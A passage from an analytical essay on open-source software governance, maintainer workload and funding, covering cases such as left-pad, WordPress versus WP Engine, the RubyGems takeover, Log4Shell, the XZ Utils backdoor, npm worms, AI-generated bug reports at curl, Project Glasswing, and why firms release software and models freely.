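A company benefits from employing a kernel maintainer because it can ask informally what kinds of changes are likely to be accepted, and it can decide how much working time the maintainer spends on the kernel. Areas that no company cares about may go without a paid maintainer. Corbet treats sign-offs as a sign of which companies are most influential, which seems right if influence means paying the people who decide. But the sign-off totals cannot show whether companies tell maintainers what to decide. One way to find out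 would be to compare how maintainers treat patches from their own employer and from its competitors, before and after they change jobs.

Later releases have had many more developers. *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* (Corbet, 2026) counted 2,362 developers and 225 known employers in April, with the top five named employers writing 37% of changes. By October, Linux 7.3 had 3,021 developers, 41% more than in February, and 807 of them were new, according to *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). All their work still has to go through the maintainers, and Kicinski said that he and his colleagues were "completely overwhelmed", partly by AI-written patches.

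### Left-pad and the power over names

Users get software from a server, so a change merged into a project doesn't reach them until the server offers it. Whoever runs the server can decide what it offers under the project's name, regardless of the project's own rules.

In 2016 the programmer Azer Koçulu had a package named "kik" on npm, the registry for JavaScript code. Kik Interactive, which made a messaging app, wanted the name for its own package and said it might involve trademark lawyers. Koçulu refused to give it up. The company that ran npm transferred the name to Kik, on the grounds that most people who typed it would expect Kik's software. Koçulu thought npm had sided with a corporation against the person who wrote the code, and on 22 March he deleted all his packages, more than 270 of them.

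One of these was left-pad, 11 lines of code that add characters to the start of a text until it reaches a given length. Widely used programming tools depended on it, often through several other packages, so thousands of projects failed to build. Another programmer published an equivalent package within about ten minutes, as left-pad's licence allowed. But many projects required the exact version that Koçulu had deleted, and their builds kept failing until npm restored it from a backup about two and a half hours after the deletion.

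The projects failed because left-pad was no longer where their tools looked for it, even though everyone still had the legal right to use it and any competent programmer could have rewritten it. Kik kept the name, and npm then stopped authors from freely deleting packages more than 24 hours after publication. This made users safer, but it also moved power from authors to the registry.

### WordPress.org and WP Engine

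WordPress is a copyleft program that runs roughly two-fifths of the world's websites. Sites normally get their updates and plugins (add-ons for things like contact forms) from WordPress.org. Matt Mullenweg, who co-founded the project, runs Automattic, which sells WordPress hosting and competes with companies such as WP Engine.

In September 2024, Mullenweg accused WP Engine of making a great deal of money from WordPress and giving little back. He put its contribution at about 40 hours of work a week, compared with nearly 4,000 from Automattic. He also said its use of the WordPress name confused customers. Automattic demanded 8% of WP Engine's revenue, in money or staff time. WP Engine replied that it was using the name lawfully and that the demand amounted to extortion.

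On 25 September Mullenweg blocked WP Engine's servers from WordPress.org. WP Engine's customers, who had no part in the dispute, could no longer update or install plugins in the usual way. WordPress.org briefly lifted the block, then restored it on 1 October, by which time WP Engine had set up its own source of updates. Later that month WordPress.org took over the listing of Advanced Custom Fields, a popular plugin that WP Engine maintained, and replaced the plugin with a renamed version, which many sites received through automatic updates. Mullenweg said this was necessary to fix a security problem and remove commercial promotion. WP Engine said he had seized its plugin without consent.

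WP Engine sued, and on 10 December a federal judge in California ordered Mullenweg and Automattic to restore its access and return the listing, which they did. The order was preliminary, so it protected WP Engine while the case continued but did not decide the disputes over the trademark and the money.

The dispute also complicates Freeman's advice, because it shows that a formal structure can hide a leader too if it leaves out the asset that everyone depends on. WordPress had a formal structure, including a non-profit foundation that owned the trademark. But Mullenweg personally owned WordPress.org, which many people had assumed belonged to the foundation. He also sat on the foundation's small board, and the foundation had given Automattic the commercial rights to the trademark.

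### Ruby Central and RubyGems

Ruby programmers download shared packages, called gems, with two tools, RubyGems and Bundler. The gems come from rubygems.org, which the non-profit Ruby Central runs. Ruby Central's *Our Stewardship* distinguishes between the code of the tools, the code of the website, and the running service on rented Amazon servers. A group of long-time maintainers had administrator rights to the GitHub repositories that held the code, but no written policy settled whether the repositories belonged to them or to Ruby Central.

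According to one maintainer's account in the forum thread *Ruby on Rails in danger?*, the maintainers lost some of their permissions in September 2025. A colleague restored them on 15 September, saying that Marty Haught, Ruby Central's director of open source, had called the deletion a mistake. But Haught kept his new status as an owner of the GitHub account. The maintainers began to write a governance policy. Three days later Haught removed all the administrators without explanation, and Ruby Central then took away their right to publish new versions of the two tools. The maintainer called this a "hostile takeover".

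Ruby Central's board later said that its relationship with one person who had extensive access had broken down, and that it had acted quickly because it believed there was a serious security risk. An independent audit could not establish whether the risk was real because important logs no longer existed. The board admitted that it had not properly consulted the maintainers.

A later incident report gave a less flattering reason. According to Briefly's *Ruby Central seeks closure with RubyGems fracture report*, the main trigger was that André Arko, one of the maintainers, had launched a competing tool and an organisation to support it without consulting Ruby Central. The report quoted a message in which Haught wrote of "accelerating removing André". A non-profit might reasonably worry about a competitor with access to its servers, which would explain removing Arko's access to the running service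 but not why everyone else lost control of the code. Some in the community suspected that Shopify, a major sponsor, was behind the decision, but heise's *Final Word* reports that Ruby Central denied its sponsors had any operational influence.

On 17 October the team that develops the Ruby language took over the two tools' repositories, but neither tool had ever been part of core Ruby, according to *The RubyGems.org takeover* (Brockmeier, 2025). Yukihiro Matsumoto, who created Ruby and leads that team, promised to work with Ruby Central and the wider community. Ruby Central kept rubygems.org and a share in managing the tools. Mike McQuaid, who had helped to mediate, called this "the best outcome that was actually attainable", according to the security company Socket.

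This case supports Freeman more clearly than Linux does. The maintainers had worked for years without agreeing on who could dismiss whom, and when they fell out with Ruby Central, the result depended on who had owner rights on a GitHub account. Some of the removed maintainers set up gem.coop, which began as a mirror (a server that copies another server's files) and later became independent. Heise expected most people to keep using rubygems.org.

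### GitHub and Hugging Face

Ruby Central could remove the maintainers with a few clicks because the project kept its code and its list of administrators in the same place. Many other projects do the same. Microsoft bought GitHub in 2018, and GitHub bought npm in 2020, so Microsoft owns both the most widely used host for open-source code and the main JavaScript registry.

A project's code is easy to move off GitHub because GitHub is built around git, a program that normally gives every developer a full copy of the project's history. Torvalds wrote git in 2005 after the company behind BitKeeper, the closed program that Linux developers had been using, withdrew its free version. Linux still keeps its official repository on kernel.org instead of GitHub. But bug reports, discussions, permissions, automated tests and donations are not part of the code's history. When the programming language Zig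 left GitHub in November 2025 for Codeberg, a host run by a German non-profit, it left its existing bug reports behind and asked people who donated through GitHub to switch to another service.

GitHub also has to respond to legal demands. In October 2020 it removed youtube-dl, a program for downloading online videos, after the American recording industry complained that the program got around copyright protection. The developers disputed this, and GitHub restored the project about three weeks later, after one of them removed the tests that referred to particular songs. Copies of the code spread widely in the meantime, but the developers were without their usual place to receive bug reports and coordinate fixes.

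Hugging Face, a private company, has a similar position in AI. It hosts millions of models, and popular programming libraries download a model from its site when a developer types the model's name. In 2022 it blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, which it considered potentially harmful. The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained the model on posts from a notoriously offensive forum, and he replied that nobody had shown any harm.

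A developer can also withdraw a model. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its pages on Hugging Face, including the one for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator. Programs that loaded the model from that page stopped working. The licence allowed others to share the weights, so users uploaded them again under another account, but developers had to update every program that used the old address. The effect was similar to the removal of left-pad, but the missing file was several gigabytes in size. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so a volunteer can keep a copy of a favourite model but could not afford to copy the whole site.

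### What mirrors and alternative registries can repair

A mirror works best for software that already exists. Many tools record a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, for each package they download. If rubygems.org disappeared, a developer could fetch the same version from a stranger's server and recalculate the hash to see whether the file had changed, without having to trust the stranger. The mirror has to keep old files even when the original host deletes them. A mirror that didn't would have copied Koçulu's deletion too. For this reason, many companies keep private copies of the packages they use.

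The next version is harder to verify because there is no earlier hash to compare it with. Somebody has to decide who may publish an update under a given name. If two registries disagree, the same name could lead to different programs, as "kik", a package name in the left-pad dispute, did before and after its transfer. Digital signatures can show that an update comes from the same author as the last one, wherever it is stored. They don't determine who the rightful author is when a project splits, and an author who has lost access to a registry still has to tell users to look elsewhere.

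In June 2025 the Linux Foundation announced FAIR, a project by WordPress developers to let sites get plugins from several independent sources, which would make it harder for one person to cut off a hosting company. But a site owner has to install FAIR first, and someone has to pay for the servers and check plugins for malicious code. WP Engine could build a replacement for WordPress.org's update service in about a week because it had engineers and a strong commercial reason. A small business with a WordPress site would probably have waited for its hosting company to fix the problem.

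## Unpaid maintenance and the security of shared code

A mirror can keep an old version of a package available after its author deletes it, but somebody still has to fix any faults found later. For much of the code that other programs rely on, one or two people do this work in their spare time.

### Why widely used code can depend on one person

curl, a program and library for transferring data over the Internet, has perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and printers, according to its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*. It started in November 1996, when a Brazilian student named Rafael Sagula posted about 100 lines of code for downloading web pages. Stenberg, who lives in Sweden, wanted exchange rates for a chat-room robot. He sent Sagula some improvements, and Sagula was not keen on handling them, so Stenberg became the maintainer.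 It was his hobby for 23 years. Since 2019 he has worked on curl full time, because some companies pay for support contracts.

Most companies that use curl pay nothing. Stenberg (2026) writes that Apple has included it in its computers since 2001 without ever being a sponsor or a customer, and that this is Apple's right. The licence requires no payment, and copying the code costs its author nothing, so a project's income may not grow even if it gains a million users.

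Even companies willing to pay for maintenance have little reason to organise the funding. Suppose that 10,000 firms use a library and that one developer could maintain it for $150,000 a year. Each firm's share is $15, less than the cost of the staff time needed to approve the payment. The same free-rider problem makes forks hard to fund, but a company that relicenses its software at least sends its users a bill. Nothing prompts users to pay for a neglected library, which seems to work normally until something goes wrong. Many firms don't know that they use such a library, because it came with another package, as left-pad often did.

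Companies pay for most of the work on some large projects, such as Linux. But in a 2024 survey of some 400 maintainers by Tidelift, which sold a service for funding them, 60% said they were unpaid. Companies tend to pay for work on the software they build their business around, and less often for the small components that software depends on.

### What the code is worth

*The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), a Harvard Business School working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, estimates the value of open-source code, which has no price, by what it would cost to pay programmers to write it again. It uses a standard formula that converts the size of a program into working time. According to The Decoder's *Study*, the data on use came from a census of open-source code inside companies' products and from BuiltWith, a service that records what software websites run.

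They calculated two totals. If c is the cost of writing a package and n is the number of companies using it, then

supply-side value = sum of c over all packages

demand-side value = sum of c × n over all packages

Supply-side value is the cost of writing every package once, while demand-side value counts that cost once for each company that uses the package. A package that costs $50,000 to write and has 4,000 corporate users adds $50,000 to the supply-side total and $200 million to the demand-side total. The supply-side total was $4.15 billion, and the demand-side total was $8.8 trillion, more than 2,000 times as much. About 3,000 people, 5% of the developers in the data, produced 93% of the supply-side value and 96% of the demand-side value.

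The larger figure assumes that without open source, every company would write its own copy of everything it uses. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, objects that most would buy the software from a firm that had written it once. By his reading, an appendix to the paper he criticizes puts the value at only $177 million on that assumption. That number is hard to interpret too, because it is far below the $4.15 billion it would cost the sellers to write the code. Whitacre also notes that the Linux Foundation, which has an interest in a large figure, sponsored the research.

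The $8.8 trillion estimate also depends heavily on the estimated number of users. According to heise online's *Harvard study*, packages in the programming languages Go and JavaScript would cost about the same to rewrite, $803 million and $758 million, but Go accounts for more than $5 trillion of the demand-side value, over four times as much as JavaScript. The paper probably also leaves out a great deal, since it does not cover operating systems.

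The figure of 3,000 developers is more relevant to who maintains shared code than the total value in the trillions. The estimate does not show whether anyone pays these developers or how many of them would be hard to replace. It also cannot be used to identify the dangerous gaps, because it values code by the cost of writing it, so a tiny package adds almost nothing to the total, however much damage its failure would do.

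Writing code is also becoming cheap compared with maintaining it. In November 2026 somebody published a version of curl that AI agents had rewritten in Rust, reportedly for $8,600. During the little over three weeks the agents took, curl's developers fixed more than 200 bugs in the original, and the copy has none of those fixes. Stenberg remarked that writing code a single time "was never the big deal with software".

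### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free library from the Apache Software Foundation that Java programs use to record what they are doing. In 2013 its developers added a feature that could make the library fetch and run code from another computer when it recorded a specially worded message. Anyone could read the feature's source code, and a great many companies used the library. An engineer at Alibaba reported the danger to Apache in November 2021, and about two weeks later attackers around the world were exploiting the flaw, which became known as Log4Shell. It had been in the code for eight years, which is hard to reconcile with Raymond's line that enough eyeballs make all bugs shallow, since that line implies that a flaw in very popular open code should not last long.

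The people who had to fix the Log4j vulnerability were volunteers with other jobs. They published four releases in December 2021 because the first fix was incomplete. One of them, Volkan Yazıcı, complained that people were bashing them over unpaid work, and over a feature they disliked but had kept so that older programs would not break. Users then had to install the fix. Most of the affected packages that Google counted in Java's main registry relied on Log4j only through other packages, so their maintainers often had to wait for those packages to be updated first. In 2022 the US Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

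Raymond's argument works best for faults that disrupt ordinary use, because each new user also tests for them. Log4Shell caused users no trouble until someone went looking for it. Very few users read the code of a logging library, and fewer still read it as an attacker would. Other old flaws fit this explanation. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw that one of the company's AI models found in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

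### How an attacker became a maintainer of XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of tools for compressing files, and most Linux systems include it. Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer, maintained it more or less alone. In October 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending him small, useful patches.

In the spring and summer of 2022, accounts with names like Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and that the project needed a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded them that this was "an unpaid hobby project". He mentioned that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. The complaining accounts left almost no trace elsewhere, and most people who have studied the case believe they belonged to the attacker.

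By early 2023 Jia Tan could merge changes and publish releases. In February 2024, more than two years after the first patch, Jia Tan released a version containing a backdoor, a hidden way into the computers that ran it. Jia Tan then urged Linux distributions to adopt it.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who also works on PostgreSQL, was running speed tests that March when he noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March. The backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable releases that most servers run.

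Jia Tan became a maintainer without breaking any rules. Lessig wrote that open projects give authority to people who earn it by writing code that works, and Jia Tan contributed working code for two years. Collin had no colleague to share the work or give a second opinion about the newcomer. Apache's requirement of three votes for a release might have made the attack harder, but XZ Utils did not have three active maintainers to cast them.

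Open source deserves part of the credit for the discovery, because Freund could follow the problem into another project's code without asking permission, which he could not have done with a closed program. But a delay alerted him, and a faster backdoor would quite possibly have reached the stable releases. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. One failed attempt also doesn't show how many others have succeeded.

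### Worms in the npm registry

Jia Tan spent years gaining the right to publish a single project, but in September 2025 attackers gained the same power over hundreds of npm packages within days by stealing developers' login details. They used a worm, a program that spreads by itself, called Shai-Hulud. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and access keys. If it found the developer's npm key, it published infected versions of that person's packages, which other developers then installed. The US cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 500 affected packages. A second wave in November hit hundreds more, and GitHub, which owns npm, tightened the login rules for publishing.

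A worm variant called ChainDrop spread through npm packages in August 2026. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) gives a much lower count than TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, whose figure comes from the security company Aikido. The attackers began by taking over GitHub accounts connected to popular libraries, though *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026) describes only one account. One of the libraries, file-entry-cache, is a small part of ESLint, a tool many JavaScript programmers use to check their code.

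Two billion monthly installs is a measure of how popular the packages normally are. It does not mean two billion infections, since automated systems download the same package again and again and many of them keep to an older version. Still, one person's stolen password could put all those users at risk. In September the original worm turned up again in four npm releases, having slipped past npm's malware scanning, as Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*

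### AI-written reports at curl

From 2019 curl paid a bounty to anyone who reported a real security flaw. Language models made it easy to produce a convincing report without understanding the code, and in 2025 fewer than one report in twenty was genuine. Stenberg ended the payments on 31 January 2026 to reduce what he called "terror reporting" in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). He also moved the reports from HackerOne, a service that handles them for many projects, to GitHub. Within a month he had moved them back, and in *curl security moves again* (2026) he called the change a mistake.

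In April, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026* wrote that the time of "AI slop" was over and that curl was suffering instead from a mass of good reports, one every 20 hours on average. If each took five hours to check, fix and write up (an invented figure), the reports would take 42 hours a week, more than one person's normal working week. By late May, reports were arriving at twice the rate of 2025. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on them, and his wife had for the first time raised concerns about his hours.

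Curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. They went on holiday, reviewed new features they had neglected and, in Stenberg's words, "truly healed and re-energized". He knew of no resulting attack, though he conceded that it was too early to be sure. Paying customers kept their support during the break, which gave other companies an obvious reason to sign up, but none did.

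The pause did not solve the problem. In October the maintainers began requiring people to report minor flaws in public, where others could help assess them. This gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users have the fix, but Stenberg accepted that risk because the key maintainers were "strained, overloaded and brought to the brink". The maintainers could not ignore minor flaws, because if a project refuses to register a genuine flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, the reporter can appeal and somebody else will register it.

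By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 188 published in its entire history up to May. Almost all the new ones were minor. AI models often find flaws in combinations of options that no real user would choose, and Stenberg argues that fixing these protects nobody and creates work for everyone who has to respond to the warning. The serious exception was a flaw that Luna Tong at Anthropic reported in September, after the company's scanner for open-source code found it. In rare conditions, it could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. It was the first vulnerability that curl had rated "high" since 2023.

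### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a much larger effort, Project Glasswing. It said that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting security flaws, and that it would not release the model generally. Instead, it gave early access to Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and others so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. It also gave $2.5 million in cash to two security programmes, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. In June the company added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access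 to its newer models.

The model found flaws much faster than people could repair them. By 22 May, Anthropic estimated that it had found 23,019 flaws in open-source software, 6,202 of them serious, according to figures quoted in *Project Glasswing* (skybrian, 2026). Anthropic had told 281 projects about 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97 (6%), according to a message on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026). For serious flaws, the figure was 75 out of 530 (14%). Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches, according to a passage from Anthropic's update on longform.social.

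Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that almost nothing had been patched and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking for trust. Timing partly explains this, since the project was less than seven weeks old and Anthropic cites an industry convention of keeping a flaw secret for 90 days so that users can update first. But his objection holds for the 23,019 suspected flaws, most of which were the model's own estimates that no maintainer had yet seen.

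curl was one of the few projects whose maintainers described their own results in detail. Stenberg signed a contract for access to Mythos, waited for weeks, and in the end received a report that someone else had produced with the model. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in 178,000 lines of code. After several hours' work, his team agreed with one, and rated it minor. Other AI tools had already led to between two and three hundred fixes in the previous eight to ten months, so Mythos was searching code that they had picked over. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing". The serious flaw that Anthropic's scanner found four months later weakens that verdict somewhat, although he does not know which model the scanner uses.

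Mythos did better on Firefox, where it found over 270 vulnerabilities, according to Security Affairs' *The world’s most “Dangerous” AI, Anthropic’s Mythos, found only one flaw*. The article also reports that Mozilla, which makes the browser, said elite human researchers could have found all of them. Few open-source projects can afford such researchers, so a tool like Mythos would make a large practical difference to most of them.

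In the 1990s, Torvalds disagreed with Raymond and said that finding a bug was harder than fixing it. Anthropic now says that the shortage is of people who can check reports and then design and distribute patches.

### AI-assisted fixes in Linux

Linux has far more paid developers than curl, and AI has begun to supply it with fixes as well as reports. In August 2026 Torvalds called an unusually large test version of Linux 7.2 part of a "new normal" and attributed the number of fixes to AI review tools, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo*. *Linux Creator Linus Torvalds Just Used AI to Fix a Kernel Bug* (Prakash, 2026) reports that he also used AI himself to track down a bug, though it still took him 18 restarts of the machine to arrive at a one-line fix.

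The merge window for Linux 7.4 brought in 19,671 commits, the most on record, according to a count by the news site Phoronix quoted in Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). AI may not be the only cause. Torvalds pointed out that people expected 7.4 to be the next version with long-term support (Rudra, *Linux 7.4’s Merge Window is Huge*, 2026), and developers try hard to get their work into such versions. Nobody can say exactly how large AI's share is. In September, Constantin's *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* (2026) observed that the kernel's tag for AI-assisted changes could show this, but the October decision that Posch reported made the tag optional.

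By November, AI-assisted fixes were common enough in the second test version of Linux 7.4 that Torvalds pointed them out. In BPF, a part of the kernel that runs small programs safely inside it, AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. Torvalds also suggested that the surge in AI-prompted patches might have peaked, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). This was only his impression of a few weeks, but a report that comes with a working fix takes a maintainer less work than a report alone.

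Even useful bug reports still take maintainers' time. On 5 November Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once, many with suggested patches. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg writes that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the patch proposed for the remaining one would have introduced the flaw it warned about. Some patches were almost right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Although 41 of the 45 reports led to something worth fixing, several maintainers spent days sorting them.

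Users probably benefit on balance, even at curl. Attackers can run the same kinds of tools, and once a maintainer fixes a flaw, attackers can no longer use it against anyone who updates. The gain is likely to be greater in projects that have had less scrutiny than curl and therefore have more serious flaws left to find, but those projects also tend to have fewer people to handle the reports. Maintainers do the extra work, seldom for extra pay, and users get most of the benefit.

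### Dependence on AI companies

Maintainers do not yet depend on any single AI company to find flaws. curl's developers use tools from OpenAI, GitHub and several smaller firms, and these produced more fixes than Mythos. Stenberg may withdraw from Anthropic's scanning service if it keeps sending trivial findings. Anthropic does not merge changes into curl, so the maintainers still decide what goes in.

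Maintainers have less choice about whether to deal with AI. Stenberg accepted the scan partly because somebody else would probably have found and reported the same flaws. A project that avoids AI tools still receives AI-written reports, and attackers can still use AI to scan its code. Anthropic also decided who could use its strongest model first, and a maintainer of software on billions of devices waited weeks for access that never came. If the best models stay restricted, their owners will learn about flaws in shared code before its maintainers do. Anthropic has used this early knowledge to warn maintainers, but they have no formal say in how it chooses projects or how quickly it sends reports.

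Most of Anthropic's commitment was credit for its own model, which can help maintainers find flaws and draft patches, but the credit doesn't provide them with an income. Large companies such as Google and Microsoft could also use it. The remaining $4 million was cash. Split equally among the 281 projects that had received reports by late May, it would give each about $14,000, less than it costs to employ a developer for a month at $200,000 a year.

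### Who pays maintainers, and on what terms

Companies, foundations and governments have all tried to fund this work, and they ask for different things in return.

| Source of money | Example | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Company sponsorship | Automattic and CodeRabbit each give curl $1,000 a month | The project chooses how to spend it |
| Company grant with training | GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund pays about $10,000 per project | Maintainers complete a three-week security course |
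| AI company | Anthropic's $4 million in cash and up to $100 million in credits | Foundations distribute the cash; credits work only on Anthropic's models |
| Foundation programme | Alpha-Omega pays for a security developer at the Python Software Foundation | The money is for security work |
| Government | Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency gave Log4j about €600,000 | Maintainers carry out agreed tasks |

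Sponsorship leaves a project the most freedom but rarely pays a salary. Two of curl's gold sponsors together pay $24,000 a year, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. Any sponsor can also stop paying when its budget is tight.

Foundations can pool money from many companies and employ someone for years. The Python Software Foundation's security developer works on problems that affect thousands of packages, which no individual package author would have time for. This arrangement suits projects that already have a foundation with staff. XZ Utils had no such foundation, and curl's developers have stayed outside any umbrella organisation to keep their independence, although Stenberg admits this leaves them "a little under-powered at times".

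The Sovereign Tech Agency, which began as a fund in 2022, spends public money on software that the economy relies on, wherever its maintainers live. By the end of 2024 it had put more than €20 million into over 60 projects. It mostly commissions specific work, such as better tests or the removal of risky old features, and it began supporting Log4j after Log4Shell. Agreed tasks make it easier to account for public money, but much of a maintainer's work is responding to whatever arrives that week. The agency has since started a fellowship that pays maintainers for this everyday work. Such a fellowship is the closest to the support Collin lacked in 2022, although a paid maintainer would still have had to judge whether Jia Tan was honest.

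Government money can also come with terms unrelated to software. In October 2025 the Python Software Foundation withdrew its application for a $1.5 million US government grant to improve the security of PyPI. The terms would have barred it from running diversity programmes, even with its own money, and the government could have demanded the grant back for a violation. The foundation's annual budget was about $5 million, so repaying a grant it had already spent could have ruined it.

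None of these programmes requires the companies that profit from a component to help maintain it. Legal duties on software suppliers may give some of these companies a stronger reason to pay. In May, after asking companies that use curl to buy support contracts, Stenberg wrote that he expected the project to "ride out this storm by ourselves".

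## Why large firms give software and models away

Most companies that use curl pay nothing towards it, yet some of the largest technology firms spend heavily on other software and AI models that they let anyone copy. Joel Spolsky, a former Microsoft product manager, explained this as ordinary business strategy in *Strategy Letter V* (2002), a post on his blog Joel on Software. He noticed that the companies that paid programmers to write open-source code usually sold something else that people buy along with it.

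### Cheap complements

Two products are complements if people tend to buy them together, like cars and petrol. When one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises, and its seller can often charge more. Spolsky concluded that "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements", meaning that they encourage enough interchangeable suppliers of the complement for competition to drive its price down. IBM spent millions on open-source business software because it was becoming a consulting firm, and clients who pay less for software have more left for consultants. Transmeta, which made processors, employed Linus Torvalds to work on Linux because a processor is no use without an operating system. Gwern, in *Laws of Tech*, thinks Spolsky probably got the idea from *Information Rules*, a 1999 book by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian.

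Suppose a buyer has $100 a month to spend on an AI model and the computing to run it. If the model's owner charges $40, a cloud company can charge at most $60 for the computing. If the model is free, the cloud company can charge up to $100. If providing the computing costs the company $50, its monthly profit from this buyer could rise from $10 to $50.

The cloud company can charge that much only if the buyer has no other supplier. If several cloud companies offer the same free model, they will undercut one another until the price is close to $50, and the buyer keeps the saving. But if they all need chips from one manufacturer, the manufacturer can raise its prices and take much of the saving.

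The strategy suits firms that already have a large share of the market for the complement. In the example above, removing the $40 monthly fee would save 100,000 buyers a total of $48 million a year. A cloud company that serves half of them could gain up to $24 million of that, while one that serves 5% could gain at most $2.4 million. If the model costs $20 million a year to develop, only the larger company has a reason to pay for it.

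Spolsky's argument is easier to apply after a decision than before it. He explained that Netscape released its browser code to sell more servers, then conceded that its managers had more likely just gone along with their developers. Sun sold computers but promoted Java, a language whose programs run on any make of computer. That made Sun's computers easier to replace, and Spolsky treated it as a blunder.

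### What firms opened and what they kept

| Release | What the firm opened | What it kept | Where it earns money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android (Google) | The basic phone operating system | The Play Store, Search and other apps | Search advertising and app sales |
| Kubernetes (Google) | A tool for running programs across many servers | Borg, its older internal system, and its data centres | Cloud services |
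| PyTorch (Meta) | Tools for building and training AI models | User data and its own products | Advertising |
| Llama (Meta) | Weights of language models | Training data and its social networks | Advertising |
| Nemotron 3 (Nvidia) | Weights and some training data | Chip designs and the software that runs on them | Chips |
| Instella (AMD) | Weights and training code of small models | Chip designs | Chips |

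Google released Kubernetes in 2014, when Amazon was far ahead of it in cloud computing. Kubernetes makes it easier for a company to move its programs from one cloud to another, which helps a cloud provider that is trying to win customers from the leader. The next year Google handed the project to the Linux Foundation's Cloud Native Computing Foundation. Kubernetes became the standard, and Amazon began selling its own Kubernetes service in 2018, but Amazon is still the largest cloud company. Rickard argues in *Commoditizing Your Complements in the Cloud Era* that cloud companies want cheap software so that they can rent out hardware, the reverse of the PC era, when Microsoft wanted cheap hardware so that it could sell an operating system.

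Meta benefits less directly, because it doesn't sell chips or cloud services on a comparable scale. It released PyTorch in 2017 and moved it to a foundation in 2022. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in 2023 that Meta benefits when developers across the industry use the same tools as its own staff. Chipmakers also adapt their products to PyTorch, which gives Meta, a very large buyer of chips, more suppliers to choose from.

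Writing about Llama in 2024, Zuckerberg said that selling access to models was not Meta's business and that he did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system, as Meta had depended on Apple's phones. A free model also hurts companies that do sell access. In *Meta Sparks A Price War*, the education company DeepLearning.AI points out that Meta can pay for its models out of advertising revenue, while some rivals depend on subscriptions and usage fees. Lowering the price of a competitor's main product is a different motive from the one in Spolsky's argument.

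Nvidia comes closest to the $100 example. In a comparison that Meta published, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 27.2 on JobBench, a test of AI agents, while a newer Meta model scored 61.8. Trailing does Nvidia little harm, because a company that prefers Meta's model may well run it on Nvidia's chips. AMD has a narrower purpose, which is to help persuade customers that they can manage without Nvidia. It did this by training Instella, first released in 2025, on its own chips.

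### Android

In 2005 Google bought the company that had started Android. Google earned most of its money from search advertising on desktop computers and expected people to begin searching on their phones. A free operating system would help manufacturers sell smartphones, and Google could make sure those phones used its search engine. By 2018 about 80% of smart mobile devices ran Android, according to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2018), which announced a €4.34 billion fine against Google.

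Google publishes the source code of each new Android version, so any manufacturer may legally change it and sell phones that run the modified version. The published code covers a phone's basic functions but leaves out Google's own apps, including the Play Store. Manufacturers told the European Commission that they needed the Play Store because customers expected to find it on a new phone and could not lawfully download it themselves. Outside China, the Play Store supplied more than 90% of the apps downloaded to Android devices. Manufacturers had to sign contracts with Google to get it.

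One set of contracts required the manufacturer to install Google Search and the Chrome browser as well. Under another, Google shared advertising revenue with large manufacturers and phone networks if they installed no competing search service on any device in an agreed range. Google also required manufacturers who wanted its apps to promise not to sell any device running a fork of Android that it had not approved.

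This last promise made it very expensive for a manufacturer to use a fork. Suppose (again with invented figures) that a company sold 50 million phones a year and put Amazon's fork, Fire OS, on one million of them. It would have lost the Play Store on the other 49 million. The Commission found that Google's terms had stopped several large manufacturers from selling Fire OS devices. Android's licence allowed them to use a fork, but a separate contract made them give up the Play Store if they did.

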